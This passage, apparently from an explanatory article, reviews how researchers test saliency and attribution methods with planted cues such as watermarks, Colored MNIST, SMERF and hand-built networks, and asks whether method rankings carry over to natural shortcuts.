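When both the artifact and the bird predict the label, there is no agreed way to divide the attribution between them. Zhou and colleagues therefore derived a range from the Shapley value, the game-theory formula behind SHAP. The two players are the pixels inside the artifact's region and the pixels outside it, and the formula divides between them the network's accuracy above the 50% expected from guessing. Each player's share is the average of the accuracy it adds when it is included first and when it is included second. Here is the calculation for a perfect network at r = 0.8.

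| Order | Added by the artifact | Added by the rest of the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact first | 50 points | 0 points |
| Artifact second | at least 20 points | at most 30 points |
| Average | at least 35 points | at most 15 points |

The artifact's share is therefore at least 35 of 50 points, or 70%. For a network with accuracy p, the rest of the photograph adds at most r − 0.5 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, and the total to divide is p − 0.5. This gives

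artifact's share ≥ 1 − (r − 0.5) / (2p − 1)

For a near-perfect network the right side is 1.5 − r, which falls from 100% at r = 0.5 to 50% at r = 1.

SHAP's attribution share for watermarks clearly fell as r rose. The plain gradient also followed the predicted range for watermarks, but only on photographs that contained a watermark. No method showed this trend for the other artifacts. Zhou and colleagues found no clear difference in the artifact's attribution between species pairs that were easy to tell apart and pairs that were hard, although they had expected less for the easy pairs. They call it concerning that many saliency maps are inconsistent with the Shapley range.

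However, the range is a questionable standard because of how Zhou and colleagues define the accuracy that one part of a photograph gives. They take two photographs that agree on that part and check whether the network's answer for one matches the label of the other. Photographs that agree on the artifact always have the same label, so the artifact gets full credit even if the network ignores it. At r = 1 the same is true of the bird. The artifact and the bird then get equal credit for every perfect network, whether it uses one or both. The range is therefore ground truth about what the data make possible rather than about the model. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem and leave open whether the definition is reasonable.

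A flat attribution share may be correct. The artifacts could have been so much easier to learn than the species that the networks relied on them almost entirely at every r, which would also explain why the choice of species pair made no difference. Adding the artifact to photographs of the other species would have settled this. SHAP's falling share for watermarks suggests that those networks started to use the birds, but there were only four networks for each artifact and value of r.

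### Colour against shape

A different test can establish reliance when natural content does predict the label. Colored MNIST, a dataset from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), consists of handwritten digits in red or green. The original label is 0 for the digits 0–4 and 1 for the digits 5–9. A quarter of the labels are then flipped at random, so r is 0.75 and a classifier that recognised every digit would be right 75% of the time. Colour predicts the new label better in the training sets, matching it for 80% of the digits in one and 90% in the other. In the test set it matches only 10%.

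| Network | Accuracy in training | Accuracy with colours reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training, greyscale digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Invariant risk minimization trains a model to use features whose relation to the label is the same in both training sets. In the experiment, it greatly reduced the reliance on colour, as intended.

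The ordinary network's fall to 17.1% accuracy on the reversed test set is the evidence that it relied on colour. A network that always followed colour would score 10% on that set and one that always followed shape would score 75%, so the ordinary network evidently followed colour on most digits. Its 87.4% training accuracy is above the 75% ceiling, but isn't good evidence of reliance because it probably includes memorised digits. If the two training sets are equally large, colour is right 85% of the time, and using shape as well can't improve on that because colour is more likely to be right whenever they disagree.

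Colored MNIST is a poor test for saliency maps because the colour and the shape occupy the same pixels. A map that highlights the digit would look right whether the network used the colour or the shape. A watermark in its own rectangle avoids this problem.

Random labels also remove any correlation between the cue and real features, which can hide false alarms. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) kept the true labels of a set of skin photographs and inserted the outline of a microscope lens into between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images. It tested methods that score whole concepts, such as "microscope", from a network's internal activity. One such method is a linear probe, a simple classifier used to detect the concept in that activity.

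One of their networks was trained on images without the lens. They audited it on images in which the correlation between the lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94, and the probe attributed up to 12% of the total importance to the lens. Their own method, ICON, which accounts for the other concepts and the diagnosis, stayed below 1%. The probe's error grew with the correlation between the lens and the disease. When labels are assigned by coin toss, a cue has no such correlation with natural content, so the probe might have passed a test on relabelled data. This evidence concerns concept methods rather than saliency maps, but it shows that a lack of competing features can change a test's result.

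### Fainter marks

A planted cue is usually easier to see than an accidental artifact. Zhou and colleagues varied the visibility of their artifacts across another 100 networks, trained on coin-toss labels in groups of five. Each group used one artifact in one region and varied only its strength. The noise, for instance, replaced 2% to 10% of the pixels in its stripe.

The hypotheses were that LIME might miss a faint mark when it divides the image into patches, and that gradients might be sharper for one. But the only consistent effect was that SHAP's share rose when watermarks were more visible. SHAP therefore does best on conspicuous watermarks, but developers most need help with faint artifacts.

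The kind of cue matters as well as its strength. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) searched for shortcuts in networks that classify skin lesions and heart recordings. Rulers in the skin images were easier to find by looking for unusual concepts inside the network. Changes in brightness and static noise in the heart recordings were easier to find by grouping the network's strategies for predicting one class. All the shortcuts could be found, but a researcher who tested only one kind would have preferred the less effective approach for the others.

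Zhou and colleagues suggest making cues more realistic with generative models, which could fill in part of a photograph or replace words in a text. Because the labels would still be random, accurate predictions would prove that the classifier relies on the edit. Keeping the edit local would be difficult, though, and if the generative model changed pixels all over the photograph, there would be no particular region for a saliency map to highlight.

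### Rules that combine several objects

A label determined by one artifact follows a very simple rule. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, built a benchmark called SMERF to compare such rules with more complex ones. Its images are 64 by 64 pixels and show up to three white objects at random positions on a black background: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. A simple rule might be that the label is 1 if the large box is present. Here is one of their five complex rules.

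| Small box | Large box | Letter | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Any or none | 1 |
| Present | Absent | Any or none | 0 |
| Absent | Present or absent | A | 0 |
| Absent | Present or absent | B | 1 |

The networks were almost perfectly accurate on new images for every combination of objects that the rule covers. This is stronger evidence than the tests with two marker tokens provided, because those tests measured accuracy only on complete cues. A network that ignored the small box, for example, would fail on some combinations.

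For each image, the rule determines which objects a saliency map should highlight. When the small box is absent, for example, the map should highlight the letter and not the large box. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar counted a method as successful if more than half of its attribution fell on the right objects.

With simple rules, every method except the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and guided backpropagation met this standard on average. With complex rules, every method's average fell, and integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT (which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a baseline image) only just reached the threshold. Only one method succeeded on every relevant combination of objects in a complex rule, and it did so for only one of the five rules. Even with a simple rule, adding an irrelevant object to the image shifted some of the attribution onto that object.

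The standard may explain some of the decline. The complex rule above depends on the absence of a small box that could have appeared anywhere, so the empty background is useful to a network, and a faithful map might reflect this. But attribution to the wrong objects also rose sharply, sometimes to about the same level as attribution to the right ones, and the absence of a box doesn't explain that. This is fairly good evidence that success with a single cue doesn't extend to conditional rules.

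Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar then replaced the black backgrounds with photographs of baseball stadiums. In the worst cases, all methods fell far below the threshold, even with simple rules. They conclude that their benchmark gives roughly an optimistic upper bound on how well a method will do in the real world.

The black backgrounds probably helped some methods more than others. Integrated gradients, with its usual black baseline, gives every black pixel a score of zero, whatever the network does with it. The four methods that did badly on simple rules don't have this advantage. Using a stadium photograph as the background removes the advantage, so part of the decline may come from losing this artificial help rather than from the difficulty of natural images.

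### Losing the real task and the real network

A network trained on labels assigned by coin toss doesn't need to recognise birds at all, whereas partial relabelling preserves the original task. Results from the chat models with a trigger word suggest that losing the original ability affects a method's scores but not necessarily its rank. All five methods scored higher on the version that had lost most of its mathematical ability, but they ranked in the same order.

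Results from one type of network can also mislead about another. Lee and colleagues, who trained those chat models for XAI-Units, also placed shapes and dinosaurs on textured backgrounds. They made a balanced dataset, in which every object appeared equally often on every background, and an imbalanced one, in which the background helped to predict the object. They trained two types of network on both datasets: a convolutional network, which builds up its answer from small neighbouring areas, and a vision transformer, which can relate any part of the image to any other. The table gives the share of attribution that fell on the object.

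| Method | Convolutional, balanced | Convolutional, imbalanced | Transformer, balanced | Transformer, imbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 94% | 52% | 71% | 58% |
| Gradient times input | 96% | 50% | 71% | 58% |
| Integrated gradients | 95% | 53% | 68% | 49% |

The imbalanced background cut the share by more than 40 percentage points for the convolutional networks, but by only 13 to 18 points for the transformers. A developer who had tried the methods on a convolutional network would therefore expect a much clearer warning than they would get from a transformer. The transformers may have used some of the background to detect the object's outline, so their lower shares in the balanced case aren't necessarily errors.

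### Writing the network by hand

Some researchers set a network's weights themselves to avoid uncertainty about what it has learned. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) begins its argument for this with a trained network that was 100% accurate on artificial images. The images contained relevant objects at the centre and at the edge, but tests showed that the network used only those at the edge. Random labels don't solve this problem either, since they establish only that a network uses something within the joint effective region.

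AttributionLab's main network has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters. It detects certain colours, counts their pixels and outputs the most common one. Every coloured pixel changes the count by the same amount, so each pixel's correct attribution is known. The images have a very dark grey background (20 on a scale from 0 to 255). Zhang, Li and colleagues counted a method as passing if its F1 score reached 0.5. Integrated gradients passed when the baseline was this shade of grey but failed when it was black, which supports the suspicion that SMERF's black backgrounds gave integrated gradients an advantage. LIME passed or failed depending on the program that divided the image into patches.

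They also used the network to examine tests that add pixels in order of importance and track the output. In one version, they made the network respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as trained networks may do. This reduced the correlation between such a test's ranking of attribution methods and the true ranking from 0.42 to 0.02. Measuring this effect requires a network whose true attributions are known.

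A hand-built network may work differently from a trained one. Lee and colleagues provide direct evidence by running the same attribution methods on both. In one of their tests, ten numerical inputs affect the output, and each of ten switches can cancel one of them. The table gives the mean squared error of the attribution scores (lower is better).

| Method | Hand-built network | Trained networks |
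|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| LIME, lasso version | 0.092 | 0.113 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 |

Integrated gradients was clearly worse than LIME on the hand-built network and better on the trained ones. Lee and colleagues think this is because a cancelled input in the hand-built network pushes internal gradients to zero, whereas a trained network probably spreads the cancellation over many neurons. The trained networks had not learned the rule perfectly, so their expected scores are approximate. But imperfect learning would not normally make a method look better, and the change is large. A method's score on an easy test is therefore not always an upper bound on its performance.

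### Shapes on busy pages and birds without wings

Two benchmarks from 2026 use trained networks and avoid random labels. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* places shapes on *Where's Waldo?* backgrounds. There are six classes, because each of the three shapes can be filled or empty. The backgrounds don't predict the class, and those in the test set don't appear in training. The paper treats a test accuracy of about 99% as evidence that networks use the shapes.

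That inference is sound for the same reason as with coin-toss labels. A network whose answer on a given background didn't depend on the shape would be right one time in six. If a network is right 99% of the time, its answer must depend on the shape for at least about 99% of the combinations of background, position and colour. So this design gives the same guarantee as random labels, but its labels describe something visible. The objects aren't natural, because it would be hard to make every species of bird appear equally often in every natural setting.

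Label reassignment also doesn't determine which part of the shape the network uses. For example, a network may tell an empty square from a filled one by checking the inside, where the background shows through. If the expected map for an empty square contains only the outline, a method that correctly highlights the inside will score worse.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues instead measure importance on the trained network by removing parts of the input, such as a bird's wings. They don't have to assume the network learned the intended rule, so the method works even for a poor classifier. They applied it to bird silhouettes, outlines converted into a series of measurements, and tables of numbers. Their classifier for the series had an F1 score of only 0.63, too low for researchers to infer much from its accuracy.

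The next table shows how much the attribution scores overlapped with the measured importance, where 1 is perfect. RISE hides random areas of the input and averages the effects.

| Method | Silhouettes | Series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | not tested | 0.98 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | not tested |

No method did well on everything, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that the best choice depends on the type of data. It also depends on how removal is defined. In the tables, they lowered each number by a hundredth of its range and recorded the change in output. This is almost the definition of a gradient, so the gradient's score of 0.98 was close to guaranteed. LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients compare the input with a more distant baseline, so they may have correctly measured the effect of a larger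 change.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' approach therefore replaces an assumption about the network with one about which intervention is right. They accept that their artificial data may miss the complexity of real applications, and recommend using the approach to complement tests on real data.

### Do the rankings carry over?

The most useful evidence would come from ranking attribution methods on both relabelled data and natural shortcuts, using networks whose reliance on the cues had been measured directly, but nobody seems to have done this.

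Rankings of attribution methods often differ even between ordinary networks trained on ordinary photographs. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) ranked methods with the test that Rong and colleagues designed to reduce leaks from the shape of removed areas. When only the type of network changed, the rankings correlated strongly in just 2 of 18 comparisons. They were also inconsistent between datasets. If rankings change this much between two networks that classify food photographs, a ranking from watermarked birds is unlikely to hold for every network.

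*Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) found much more agreement. It ranked 16 kinds of attribution map on 15 combinations of dataset and network, including chest X-rays, and SmoothGrad came first in almost every ranking. But consistency doesn't prove a ranking is right, since a test could be biased towards one style of map every time. SHAP did best on the bird photographs, and SmoothGrad was among the weakest methods on SMERF.

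The sign of attribution scores may matter less for planted cues than for natural images. Ignoring the sign helped gradients find marker tokens in BERT and watermarks in BackX. But *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) compared 23 methods on ImageNet photographs and found the sign more important than researchers had assumed. The reason may be that a planted cue mainly has to be located, while an ordinary photograph contains evidence for and against an answer. The tests also measured success differently, so realism may not explain the whole difference.

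The same difficulty affects *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026), which tests attribution methods with the same three types of network on computer-drawn birds and on ImageNet. It removes parts of the birds in two ways but deletes grid squares from the photographs. It does not average the two sets of results into one ranking, which is sensible because a disagreement between them could come from the images or the measure.

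Research on removing shortcuts has a similar problem. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that the best methods on one benchmark could do badly on another. They advise choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to one's own problem. For attribution, that would mean planting a cue that resembles the suspected shortcut, such as a faint change in brightness for differences between scanners or a small piece of text for timestamps.

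At least one method has done well on planted cues and then found a natural shortcut. After the tests on skin photographs, Rane and colleagues applied ICON to a network that identifies binge drinkers from brain scans with 60% accuracy. ICON identified the person's sex as a shortcut, and they report that independent checks confirmed this. We can't tell from one success whether the method that ranks first on planted cues will usually rank first on natural ones. The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* still calls it challenging to find complex shortcuts with standard attribution software.

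### A dry run before the real model

These limits matter less if the purpose is to find faults in a method rather than to rank methods. Zhou and colleagues recommend that before developers analyse the network they care about, they train another one that is certain to use a known feature and check that their method highlights it. If the method misses a watermark that determines every answer, they have little reason to trust it when it finds nothing suspicious in a cancer detector.

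Zhang, Li and colleagues argue that developers usually claim their attribution methods work for a whole class of networks, so a single network on which a method fails refutes the claim. Passing proves much less, because the method may still fail on another network. But a failure counts only if it is real, and a correct method can look wrong when the network uses only part of the cue, predicts one class by default or needs a suppressor. Integrated gradients also did worse on a hand-built network than on trained ones. A failure on an easy test therefore needs an explanation before anyone relies on the method for a harder one.

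Looking for that explanation can be worthwhile. Lee and colleagues built a network in which some inputs raise the scores of all classes equally and so can't affect the predicted probabilities. DeepLIFT, as implemented in the widely used library Captum, had an error of 62.9 on this network, while every other method they tested had none. They traced the error to a normalisation step that Captum applied when explaining the probabilities, although DeepLIFT's designers had recommended it for explaining the raw scores. Correcting this reduced the error to zero. On trained networks, the faulty version had an error of only 0.002, so a more realistic test would probably have missed the fault.

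To learn much about a particular cancer detector from a dry run, developers should use the same type of network, similar X-rays and the same attribution settings. They could start with coin-toss labels and a clear timestamp, then make the timestamp fainter and raise r. As r approaches 1, accuracy stops being evidence that the network relies on the timestamp, so they would also need to add and remove the timestamp on test images and record how often the network's answer changes.
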